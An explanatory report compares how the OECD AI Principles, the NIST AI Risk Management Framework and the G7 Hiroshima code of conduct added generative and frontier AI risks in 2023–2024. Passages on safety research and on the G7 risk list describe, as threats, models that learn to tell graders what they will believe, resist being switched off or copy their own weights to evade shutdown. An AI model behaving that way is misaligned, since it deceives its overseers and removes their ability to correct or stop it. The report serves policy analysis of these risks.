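# How the OECD AI Principles, the NIST AI framework and the G7 code of conduct took in generative and frontier AI risks, 2023–2024

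## What did "trustworthy AI" instruments cover before ChatGPT?

Trustworthy AI is a policy framing in which governments judge AI systems by a list of qualities, such as safety, fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. Since 2019, governments have written versions of that list into several voluntary instruments. These include the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries; the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency; and a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7 group of large democracies. All three are soft law, meaning agreed rules that carry political or reputational weight but no legal penalty.

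When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the OECD Principles were three and a half years old, NIST was finishing its framework, and the G7 code did not exist. ChatGPT turned generative AI (AI that produces new content such as text, images or code) into a mass product. It ran on a foundation model, which is a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Within twenty months, the G7 had issued its code, the OECD had revised its Principles twice, and NIST had added a supplement on generative AI to its framework. All of that work built on the older texts and their idea of safety.

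### The OECD Principles of 2019

An OECD group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. On 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it.

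The first half holds five "values-based" principles:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. Those who build or run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and keep safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination".
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
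4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly throughout their lives, and their makers should keep traceable records and manage risk continuously.
5. Accountability. Developers and operators answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

The second half makes five recommendations to governments: invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem of data and infrastructure, shape a policy environment that lets developers experiment, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. These recommendations mention safety only in passing, in connection with workplaces and data sharing.

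### The NIST framework of January 2023

In the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 278h–1*, Congress ordered NIST to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI within two years of January 2021. The statute also lists a dozen aspects of trustworthiness for NIST to define, with safety third, between transparency and privacy. NIST held three workshops, took comments on two drafts, and published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) two months after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the drafting therefore predated ChatGPT, though the final text mentions generative AI.

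NIST reduced the list to seven characteristics. A trustworthy system does what it is meant to do and keeps doing it ("valid and reliable"). It is safe, withstands attacks and shocks ("secure and resilient"), and protects privacy. People can learn how it works and why it gave a particular result ("explainable and interpretable"). Its makers are open about it and answer for it ("accountable and transparent"), and they keep harmful bias in check (fairness). NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. The characteristics can conflict (a more accurate system may be harder to interpret), and NIST leaves decision-makers to weigh the trade-offs in context.

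The working part of the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants. Under "govern", its executives decide who is accountable for the tool and how much risk the company will accept. Under "map", staff write down what the tool is for, who will use it, which laws apply and whom it could hurt. They should then know enough for an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under "measure", the company tests the tool for accuracy, bias, privacy leaks and so on, in conditions similar to those recruiters will work in. Under "manage", it ranks the risks it has found, reduces or accepts them, and keeps a way of switching the tool off. The "govern" function applies throughout the other three, and NIST expects users to repeat the whole cycle as the system and its surroundings change.

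The functions contain 72 subcategories, which NIST words as outcomes, and an organisation may choose among them. The subcategory that deals most directly with safety, MEASURE 2.6, calls for regular safety evaluation and for a system that can "fail safely". NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page, the White House told the institute in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

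### Who has promised what to whom

An OECD recommendation, unlike an OECD decision, is not legally binding. In 2019 the OECD said recommendations had "great moral force" and expected adherents, the countries that accept one, to do their utmost to implement it. Members that do not intend to do so usually abstain. The current edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses more restrained language, describing a recommendation as a political commitment that adherents should do their best to implement. By the OECD's count, 42 countries signed up at the start, and it now lists 47 adherents. Companies cannot adhere. The five principles call on "all AI actors", which includes any organisation or individual with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, but this is an appeal to developers rather than a commitment like the one governments make.

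NIST addresses its framework directly to organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Congress made the framework voluntary and barred NIST from using it to require particular technology products. The same is true of profiles, which apply the general framework to one setting or technology. NIST's first examples were hiring and fair housing. It also allowed for "cross-sectoral" profiles, on matters common to many industries, and named the use of large language models (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) as a possible subject, so the framework already allowed for the generative AI profile that NIST published in July 2024.

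The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the narrowest audience. It offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse it. The seven governments promised no enforcement and left each jurisdiction to implement the code in its own way. They presented it as something to follow while they worked on more lasting rules, but they did commit to proposing monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others. The code builds on the OECD Principles, but its eleven actions address developers directly.

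### Safety as product safety

Under principle 1.4 of the 2019 OECD text, an AI system should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", whether people use it normally, misuse it in foreseeable ways or run it in other adverse conditions. The word "unreasonable" will be familiar to anyone who has dealt with product liability. The explanatory page, the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, points to consumer-protection law as a place where governments have already identified unreasonable safety risks, and leaves it to them to work out how far that law applies to AI. The examples on the page are connected cars and home appliances, in which a security flaw can become a physical danger. (The page now displays the 2024 wording of the principle, but its rationale still follows the 2019 arrangement, so it probably reflects the earlier thinking.)

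NIST used an international technical standard's definition of safety. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST advised developers to draw on safety practices in transport and healthcare, and to rely on simulation, testing in the domain where the system will be used, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut the system down or intervene.

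Both texts describe AI as a product with a known purpose and a known deployer. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions, and did not mention producing content. The cases in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), a companion book that drew on the same expert group, likewise involve software with a specific task, such as approving loans, screening job candidates, diagnosing disease or landing aircraft. In each case, someone can say what a mistake would look like. NIST also wanted users to document a system's intended purposes and the settings in which they would deploy it, and later to check whether it achieved those purposes.

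The OECD Principles and the NIST framework both addressed unplanned uses of AI, but they started from a system's intended use and defined other uses as departures from it. The OECD Principles covered foreseeable misuse from the beginning. NIST's definition of robustness included behaving well in "uses of AI systems not initially anticipated", and its mapping stage included the risks of using a system beyond its intended purpose.

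### Safety as the safety researchers meant it

A separate research community had been using the word "safety" for other problems. One is dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do that would help somebody cause large-scale harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. This danger comes from competence rather than malfunction, since a model that gives a would-be poisoner correct instructions does well on accuracy.

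Misaligned goals are a separate concern. Training rewards a model for behaviour that people can observe and score, and the model may come to pursue something that only coincided with high scores. For example, a model that has learned to tell the truth and one that has learned to say what its graders will believe give the same answers when the graders can check them. They differ only on questions the graders cannot check, which are also the ones where people would most like to rely on a model.

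Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The argument linking it to misaligned goals is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it once somebody switches it off, so a capable enough system has a reason to resist. People still dispute how likely this is and how soon it could happen, but the idea had reached the OECD by the summer of 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) records differing views on the likelihood and timing of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could exceed human-level intelligence across a broad range of activities. It also records broad agreement among experts that governments should plan for the possibility and reduce the risks well in advance.

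Product safety is about whether a product does its job without hurting anyone, but the researchers were concerned with what a system could do in anyone's hands, or on its own, whatever its intended purpose.

### Why a general-purpose model is a bad fit

The framework is harder to apply to a developer whose single model drafts letters, writes software, tutors children and answers questions about chemistry than to the company with the hiring tool. At the mapping stage, this developer has to write down the model's intended purposes. The list will either never end or shrink to something like "general assistance", which is too vague to derive a safety test from. Measuring is no easier, because NIST wants results from conditions similar to the deployment setting, and those settings are at thousands of other firms.

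NIST was aware of much of this. It wrote that organisations developing a system "often will not have information about how the system may be used", and that a firm deploying somebody else's pre-trained model may not recognise the risks of its own use. Its list of risks that set AI apart from ordinary software included the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail, and it said that earlier guidance could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI". Its approach was to treat responsibility as shared by everyone involved, which is reasonable for a hiring tool, where the seller and buyer can divide the work. This helps less with a hazard that is in the model before anyone buys it, and that an outsider could exploit by stealing the model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model.

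The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, within legal and industry requirements. A company that screens job applicants badly may face lawsuits and reputational damage, so it has some reason to choose sensibly. But a developer that decides how much risk to accept of its AI helping someone cause a pandemic is deciding for people who have no say. NIST conceded that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions of risk tolerance remain unresolved.

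MANAGE 2.4 in the NIST framework has a similar gap. Under it, organisations keep mechanisms to deactivate systems whose results are "inconsistent with intended use". These mechanisms only help if operators notice the inconsistency and the off switch works, and people worried about loss of control doubt both.

The older instruments could arguably be read to cover the researchers' concerns, since foreseeable misuse can include weapons. In early 2023, though, they mostly did not address those concerns specifically. The NIST framework called for development and deployment to stop where "catastrophic risks are present" until the organisation could manage them, which is strong language for a voluntary document. But it did not define a catastrophic risk, describe a test for one or give anyone outside the organisation the job of deciding whether one was present. A developer of a frontier model (one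 of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could have followed the framework in good faith without checking whether the model could help build a weapon.

### From ChatGPT to the NIST profile

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 26 January 2023: NIST published version 1.0 of its framework, with Elham Tabassi as the author of record.
- May 2023: The G7 set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of international talks on AI, and asked the OECD to contribute. The OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023) describes the expert roundtable that followed on 31 May.
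- 30 October 2023: The G7 code came out, by the date on the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) page. On the same day a US executive order directed NIST to write guidance on generative AI. NIST lists that order as rescinded on 20 January 2025.
- November 2023: Governments including China, the EU and the US issued the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, call a rare display of international alignment. On 8 November the OECD Council changed its definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI.
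- 1 December 2023: The G7's digital ministers endorsed the wider policy package that contains the code, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, recount.
- 3 May 2024: OECD ministers revised the Principles, adding among other things a provision on overriding or decommissioning harmful systems. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, some governments signed a declaration on severe AI risks.
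- July 2024: NIST published its generative AI profile, which covers twelve risks.

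## How did frontier risks enter the G7 code of conduct?

Most of the frontier risks in the G7 code came from a list that the White House had agreed with American AI companies three months earlier. When surveyed, G7 members had raised different concerns, mainly disinformation, copyright and privacy. The code includes both sets of risks, and lists self-replicating models directly above breaches of data-protection law.

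### The survey and the September draft

In May 2023, the G7 leaders set an agenda for the Hiroshima AI Process that covered governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use of the technology, according to the OECD's *Generative AI Issues* page. The leaders also accepted that members' approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary", The Express Tribune reported. Officials from the member countries formed a working group on 30 May and met on 31 May and 5 July.

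In June 2023 Japan, which held the G7 presidency, sent the other members a questionnaire about generative AI, and the OECD analysed the answers. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents them as a snapshot of the first half of that year. Every respondent named disinformation and opinion manipulation as a risk, and most named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy, according to a report for the Japanese digital-policy institute JIPDEC (上河辺, 2023, *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*). Later that year Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, gave Canadian parliamentarians the same ranking, with bias and discrimination fourth, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca.

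The digital ministers met by video on 7 September, endorsed the OECD's analysis and published ten one-line draft principles for developers. In their statement, the G7 (2023) ministers listed the survey's main concerns as transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The statement does not mention weapons or self-replication. The draft principle closest to these risks called only for "appropriate safety measures" and consideration of societal risks before a system goes on the market.

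The detailed list of risks came with the code on 30 October. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to the code and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The framework that ministers endorsed on 1 December consists of the OECD's analysis, a set of guiding principles, the code, and plans for joint projects. The guiding principles are the code's eleven headings without the detail, plus a twelfth principle on the responsible use of AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that the twelfth is missing from the code.

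### Where the EU, the US and Japan differed

The EU wanted a voluntary code because its AI legislation was slow. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition and digital chief, told reporters in May 2023 that the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "way too late", according to The New Daily's *‘We need to act now’* (2023). She wanted companies to sign up to a code within months. Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) reported that the EU and the US would draft it together and propose it to the G7 leaders.

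For the EU, then, the code was a stopgap. In a Reuters story carried by TechCentral, Věra Jourová, another senior member of the European Commission, called it a bridge until regulation was in place. The story contrasted the EU's strict line with a more hands-off approach in the US and Japan. *Generative AI* (Malgieri and Kamath, 2023), a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly described the EU's approach as prescriptive and risk-based, and Japan's as voluntary, collaborative and industry-led, with no plans for statutory rules on generative AI. It described the US approach as also voluntary and industry-led, but with rules for government purchasing and protection of civil rights.

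The contrast was less sharp in 2023 than it later became, at least in official statements. In July, the White House published the companies' commitments, called them a first step towards binding obligations, and promised to work with allies on an international code.

The G7 members agreed in their September statement that each jurisdiction could apply the principles in its own way, through law, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture. On the day the code came out, Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) described the members' regulatory approaches as "notably different". Schildkraut and Millar (2024), two lawyers at Arnold & Porter who advise companies on compliance, titled their assessment *The Illusion of International Consensus*.

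All of this reporting concerns how far to regulate. There is little in it about whether the governments disagreed over which risks to list, and none of these accounts identifies a government that proposed or resisted a particular clause. According to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), the members reached agreement while Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, was on a trip to Washington and New York. Malgieri and Kamath write that the G7 developed the principles and the code from EU and US drafts. The US contribution is easy to trace because most of the White House text is still visible in the code.

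### Eight commitments became eleven actions

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, issued in July 2023, contains eight commitments endorsed by companies that included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The G7 code has a counterpart to each commitment, in a different order, and three actions with no counterpart in the White House document.

| G7 action (October 2023) | US companies' commitment (July 2023) | What the G7 added |
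|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks | 1. Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders | Testing at several points in a system's life; traceable records |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment | 4. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Monitoring for incidents and misuse |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | 6. The same | Evaluations of risks to human rights |
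| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2. Share information on risks and capabilities | Incident reporting |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk-management policies | None | The whole action |
| 6. Invest in security controls | 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Physical security; protection of algorithms, servers and datasets |
| 7. Authenticate content and show its provenance | 5. Watermarks or provenance for audio and visual content | Other kinds of content, "where technically feasible" |
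| 8. Prioritise research on risks | 7. Research on societal risks | Safety and security in the heading; environmental impacts |
| 9. Use AI on the world's greatest challenges | 8. The same, for society's challenges | The UN's development goals |
| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | None of its own | A separate action |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | None of its own | A separate action |

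Most of this structure was in place by September. The ministers' ten draft principles were the eight American commitments plus risk-management policies and technical standards. The draft did not yet cover data or intellectual property, which the ministers said they would continue to consider.

The three additions fit what the G7 had been discussing since the spring. In April its digital ministers adopted an action plan that included closer co-operation on technical standards for AI, as 上河辺 recounts. In June the members' data-protection authorities declared that developers of generative AI must obey existing privacy law. Intellectual property was on the leaders' original agenda and ranked high in the survey. Malgieri and Kamath connect the fifth action, on risk management, with the "risk-based approach" of the EU's AI Act. The fifth action also overlaps considerably with the "govern" function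 in NIST's framework, since it covers staff training, accountability and policies that companies keep up to date.

The new actions vary in strength. Under the fifth, organisations "should" have risk-management policies and are expected to disclose them. The eleventh mostly uses softer language. It lists privacy-preserving training methods and tests for leaks of confidential data as options, and encourages developers to adopt appropriate safeguards for copyright. The soft wording on copyright may reflect a split between Japan and the EU. Malgieri and Kamath report that Japanese law shielded developers of foundation models from copyright claims, while EU negotiators were considering a duty to respect authors' reservations of their rights. A firmer clause would have been hard to reconcile with both positions.

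Some of the shared wording is too close to be a coincidence. The cyberattack items in the July commitments and the G7 code carry the same 21-word caveat that such abilities can also help defenders. Both texts tell developers to guard against insiders as carefully as they guard their most valuable trade secrets. The G7 also kept the phrase "organizations making these commitments", which made sense in July, when companies were making commitments, but in October governments were addressing companies that had not yet signed anything. In *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the European Commission promised signatories soon, but Sifted found no list of them on the day of the announcement.

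### The two lists of risks

Under their first commitment, the American companies agreed to design their red-teaming around five kinds of risk. The first G7 action has seven.

| Risk | US list (July 2023) | G7 list (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and "non-state actors" |
| Cyberattack | Abilities that can "aid" the discovery and use of software flaws | "Offensive" abilities that can "enable" it |
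| Tools and physical systems | Effects of tool use, including control of physical systems | Moves this under health and safety; adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models' capacity to copy themselves | Adds "training other models" |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Adds harm to individuals and communities, and breaches of law, including privacy law |
| Democracy and human rights | Absent | Includes disinformation and harm to privacy |
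| Chain reaction | Absent | One event whose effects spread as far as a whole city, field of activity or community |

The first four rows are what safety researchers would call dangerous capabilities, and all four come from the White House list. The G7 added "nuclear", which completed the usual set of CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Both texts are about AI lowering the barriers to obtaining a weapon, and the mention of non-state actors makes the reasoning clearer. A state with a weapons programme already employs specialists, so advice from a model may add little. It could matter much more to a small group with some money and no expertise.

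Self-replication means that a model copies its own weights to another computer and runs there. If a model could do this without permission, switching off the original would no longer be enough to stop it. This is the item on the list closest to loss of control. The G7 widened it to include "training other models" without explaining why. The phrase could refer to a model that builds a successor without people checking the result, but read literally, it also covers the common practice of training one model on another's output. A developer testing for this risk would first have to decide which meaning the G7 intended.

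In July the White House had described self-replication as a "capacity" that a model might have, which a testing team can check by seeing whether the model manages the steps in a sandbox. The G7's October text referred instead to "risks from models", which is slightly further from a description of a test.

The item on democracy and human rights seems to come from the survey. Disinformation was the only risk that every G7 respondent named, and the White House text does not mention it, although its commitment on watermarks deals with fake audio and images. Privacy appears in two of the seven G7 items.

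The origin of the chain-reaction item is less clear. It has no American counterpart, so it may have come from the EU draft or from another member, but this is a guess. The item describes damage "up to" an entire city, which fits poorly with the worst outcomes that researchers worry about, such as a pandemic, which would not be confined to one city. The wording suits an accident that spreads through connected systems, such as a software fault that takes down a regional power grid and then the hospitals that depend on it. After the list, the G7 promised work on "systemic risks" in particular, but it did not define that term either.

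### What became weaker and what became stronger

The sentence that introduces the list of risks changed more than the list did. In July the companies promised to give the risks "significant attention", but under the October code organisations were to devote attention to them "as appropriate". The new wording dropped "significant" and let each developer judge whether a given risk deserved attention at all. There is a reasonable case for this, because the code was for a wider set of organisations than the July commitments, including universities and public bodies, and a laboratory that makes a weather model has little reason to test whether it could help someone make nerve agents. The G7 could have limited "as appropriate" to systems of that kind, but it did not, so the developer of a leading chatbot can rely on the phrase too.

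The G7 code also used weaker language than the White House commitments on rewards for people who find flaws. The White House had companies "commit to establishing" bounty systems, contests or prizes, or to extending their existing ones to AI. The G7 encouraged organisations "to consider" helping outsiders find and report problems, and gave bounties as an example. Red-teaming was the subject of the first White House commitment, but the G7 code listed it as one of several possible testing methods.

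In July, companies agreed to share information with each other on "dangerous or emergent capabilities". An emergent capability is one that appears in a model without anyone having planned it, often as developers make the model larger. Under the fourth action in the G7's October code, organisations share information on dangerous "intended or unintended capabilities". This wording is broader because it includes dangerous capabilities that a developer built on purpose, but narrower because it leaves out emergent capabilities that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Early warning depends on sharing information about these, because nobody has studied how an unplanned capability could be used. Under the October wording, a developer can wait to share information until it has decided that a new capability is dangerous.

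The same July commitment gave the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as an example of a shared standard that companies might develop or adopt. The G7 kept the call for shared standards but dropped the example. It also added that reporting should protect intellectual property rights, which gives companies another ground for withholding information.

Other parts of the G7 text are stronger than their source. The July red-teaming promise applied to major public releases. Under the G7 code, developers should test systems in secure environments at several points in their life, especially before deployment, and act on what they find. They should also keep technical documentation up to date and make datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The aim is that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". Traceability and the word "unreasonable" both appear in the 2019 OECD Principles, so this action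 combines older product-safety language with a list of frontier risks.

The G7 also expanded the security measures. Under the July commitment, companies would treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property and show them only to staff who needed them. The G7 kept the secure storage and limited access, and added a process for handling vulnerabilities, with regular reviews of whether the protection still suits the risk. It also named unauthorised access as a danger alongside unsanctioned release.

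The public reports are a closer call. The American companies agreed to publish the safety evaluations they had carried out, including those on dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. The G7's version covers safety, security, societal risks and human rights, along with the results of red-teaming, and has no exception of that kind. It does not mention dangerous capabilities either. A company could thus publish a report in line with the third action and describe its weapons testing in a sentence. (A public scheme for such reports opened only in February 2025.)

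### Which models the texts cover

Where the July commitments referred to particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the benchmarks. The commitments therefore did not require companies to red-team GPT-4, which millions of people were using.

The G7 code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. It does not exempt models already in use, and it could apply to an advanced system that is not generative, such as one that controls machinery. The code applies from design to use, so it also covers a model used only by a company's own staff.

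The G7 gave up a clear way to tell whether a model is covered. In July 2023, a developer could at least compare its new model with five named products. The code has no list, measure of computing power or test score, so a company with the second- or fifth-best model has to decide for itself whether it belongs to the most advanced group. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the loose definition probably reflects a wish to keep up with changes in the technology. That is plausible, since a list of 2023 models would be outdated by now. But a definition can be flexible and still make clear which models it covers, for instance by setting a measurable limit that is reviewed every year.

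### The sentence on what is "not acceptable"

The code's only outright prohibition comes just before the eleven actions. The G7 calls it "not acceptable" for organisations to develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, help terrorists or criminals, do particular harm to individuals or communities, or create "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights.

The White House text has no equivalent instruction. The closest forerunner is a line in the G7 ministers' September statement, which opposed misuse of AI that undermines democratic values, suppresses free expression or threatens human rights. In October the governments turned this opposition into an instruction to developers, dropping free expression and adding terrorism, crime and safety. They also extended it to the development of AI, so a company could breach it before releasing anything.

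On paper, this is the strongest language in the document, but it sets no threshold at which a developer has to stop. A threshold needs something to measure, a level and a consequence. For example, a company might test whether people without training in biology can complete the main steps towards growing a dangerous virus with a model's help. If more than a set share succeed, the company keeps the model off the market until its safeguards pass a further test. Everyone involved can then see whether the company crossed the threshold and what it has to do next.

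The G7 sentence does not define "substantial", refer to any test, or give anyone outside the company the job of judging the risk. If two developers got the same worrying result from the virus experiment, one might decide that the risk is substantial and cancel the release, while the other might add a filter, decide that the remaining risk is modest and go ahead. Both could say that they followed the code. NIST's framework was just as vague about "catastrophic risks", but it called for a halt, whereas the G7 did not say what a developer should do with a system that already poses a substantial risk.

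The published documents do not explain the omission. One likely reason is that nobody had agreed on how to measure these risks. In July the White House described the evaluation of models' safety and capabilities as an open area of scientific inquiry, and governments would have had trouble setting a threshold for tests that did not exist yet. The other likely reason is political, since a threshold with a duty to stop would work much like a regulation, and the members had already agreed to go their own ways on regulation. The EU was then finishing a law that bans specific AI systems for posing unacceptable risks. The G7 sentence sounds similar but does not specify what it rules out.

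### Habuka and Socol de la Osa's analysis

Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University and David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University, who broadly support the code, wrote the most detailed academic study of it among those discussed here. They sort its eleven actions into three groups. Six actions concern risk management and governance: testing, monitoring after release, risk policies, security, content authentication, and data. Two concern stakeholder engagement (public reporting and information sharing), and three concern ethical and societal considerations (research, global challenges, and technical standards).

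They value the code mainly as a link between different legal systems. A company that works in several G7 countries faces an EU law, sector-by-sector rules elsewhere and guidelines in Japan. They compare these with the code and find that the contents already overlap a good deal, so governments could use the code as a common reference. They expect it to have practical force without being law. Companies might write it into contracts or follow it in anticipation of regulation, and courts might use it to decide whether a company had been careless. They also note that most developers of advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so a common approach among a few governments would reach much of the industry.

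The routes into national systems differ. Japan was quickest, putting the Hiroshima principles directly into its *AI Guidelines for Business* of April 2024. Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw the codes of practice required by the EU's AI Act as a possible route, because their drafters must take international approaches into account. They hoped that the code would also inform legislation in the US, where more than 105 draft bills on AI were in circulation by August 2024.

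Their main criticism is that a "lack of specificity" limits the code's practical use. They want the G7 to agree on a common vocabulary first, through either a glossary or shared methods for classifying AI systems by risk. The EU and the US were already defining 65 key terms together. The next steps would be stronger frameworks for risk management, harmonised standards across a system's life, and better ways of involving stakeholders. They also propose adding ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress and guidelines for governments' own use of AI, both of which the code lacks.

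A shared vocabulary could help with several problems in the text by settling which systems count as advanced, what "training other models" covers and how large a "substantial" risk is. However, the analysis pays little attention to the frontier risks themselves. Its summary of the first action mentions red-teaming and trustworthy systems but none of the seven listed risks. This omission is understandable in a study of whether legal systems fit together, but it makes the overlap look more complete than it is. Two countries can both require "risk management" but disagree about whether that includes testing a model for help with nerve agents.

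The Washington think tank CSIS calculated in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) that the G7 had about eleven months, until February 2025, to add substantial detail to the code. If it did, the EU might presume that companies following the code also met the EU's own code of practice for general-purpose models. The G7 spent the time on a reporting scheme, which opened that February. The timeline in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* runs to March 2026 and lists no revised version of the code.

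## What did the OECD change in 2024, and why?

The OECD edited its existing Principles in two steps and did not draw up a list of frontier risks like the one in the G7 code. Most of the edits are only a few words long. In November 2023 the OECD replaced the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 it changed all five values-based principles. The OECD (2024) explained most of the changes in a report to its governing Council on how countries were using the Principles. One of the reasons it gave was the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, which the Principles themselves do not mention.

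A revision might have come in 2024 even without ChatGPT, because in 2019 the OECD Council had ordered a report on the Principles within five years, by May 2024. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the new wording on 4 April, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). EU governments' delegates examined it on 23 April and raised no reservations about its substance, and ministers adopted it on 3 May. The committee that proposed the new wording also prepared the report, so the report gives the official justification for each change but does not record who argued for what.

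### The new definition of an AI system

The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, which was an awkward fit for chatbots and image generators that produce essays and pictures. In November 2023, the OECD added "content" to the list. It says it wanted to make clear that the Principles apply to generative AI.

The new definition also drops the condition that a system's objectives be "human-defined", and refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives". A bank that commissions a loan-scoring tool can write down what the tool should predict, but nobody writes down everything a chatbot should aim at, and what it ends up pursuing results from its training. Under the old wording, someone could have argued that a system whose objectives nobody had defined was not an AI system. The new wording rules that out. It can also cover systems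 that pursue goals their makers never chose, which worry safety researchers, though the OECD called the edit a clarification and gave no sign of having misaligned goals in mind.

A third change added "adaptiveness after deployment" to the ways AI systems can vary, because some keep changing once people are using them. The 2019 definition mentioned only "varying levels of autonomy". If a system keeps changing, a safety test before launch covers only the version tested. In a smaller edit, the OECD replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones to match other international texts.

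The OECD revised the definition six months before the rest, citing a "window of opportunity" that it did not explain. The most likely reason is that lawmakers needed a definition. The EU was finishing its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating a convention on AI. Both adopted the OECD's new definition, so this part of a voluntary text is now in binding law.

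In May 2024 the OECD also simplified its description of an AI system's lifecycle, following a format that it and NIST were already using. The lifecycle now includes adapting an existing model to specific tasks, which is how many companies use a foundation model, and it lists retirement as a separate phase. Both changes are substantive, although the OECD called the new version "substantively the same" in the Council report. The definition of "AI knowledge", meaning the skills and resources people need to take part in the lifecycle, now also includes managing risks.

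### The five principles, old and new

The table compares the 2019 wording with the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Principle | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | "Sustainable development and well-being" | Adds "environmental sustainability" |
| 1.2, heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy" |
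| 1.2(a) Values | No mention of false information | Adds misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI" |
| 1.2(b) Safeguards | "Human determination" | "Human agency and oversight"; adds misuse and unintended uses |
| 1.3 Transparency | Plain information for challenging an outcome | Plain information for understanding an output, "where feasible and useful" |
| 1.4(a) Safety | No "unreasonable safety risk" | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
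| 1.4(b) | Traceability | Overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems |
| 1.4(c) | Risk management | Information integrity |
| 1.5 Accountability | One sentence on who answers for a system | Adds traceability, risk management and responsible business conduct |

The OECD added environmental sustainability to the principles because concern about it had grown, citing the energy and water that AI consumes. The text of principle 1.2 had covered privacy since 2019. The OECD added privacy to the heading in 2024 because it had ranked high among the risks of generative AI in the OECD's own work and in the priorities of the G7 and the EU.

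### Misuse and human oversight

The 2019 Principles covered "foreseeable use or misuse", but only in the safety principle. Under the revised principle 1.2, developers and operators should also have safeguards against risks from intentional or unintentional misuse and from uses outside a system's intended purpose. The misuse no longer has to be foreseeable. This partly fixes the Principles' poor fit with general-purpose models, because developers now have less reason to deny responsibility for uses they didn't plan.

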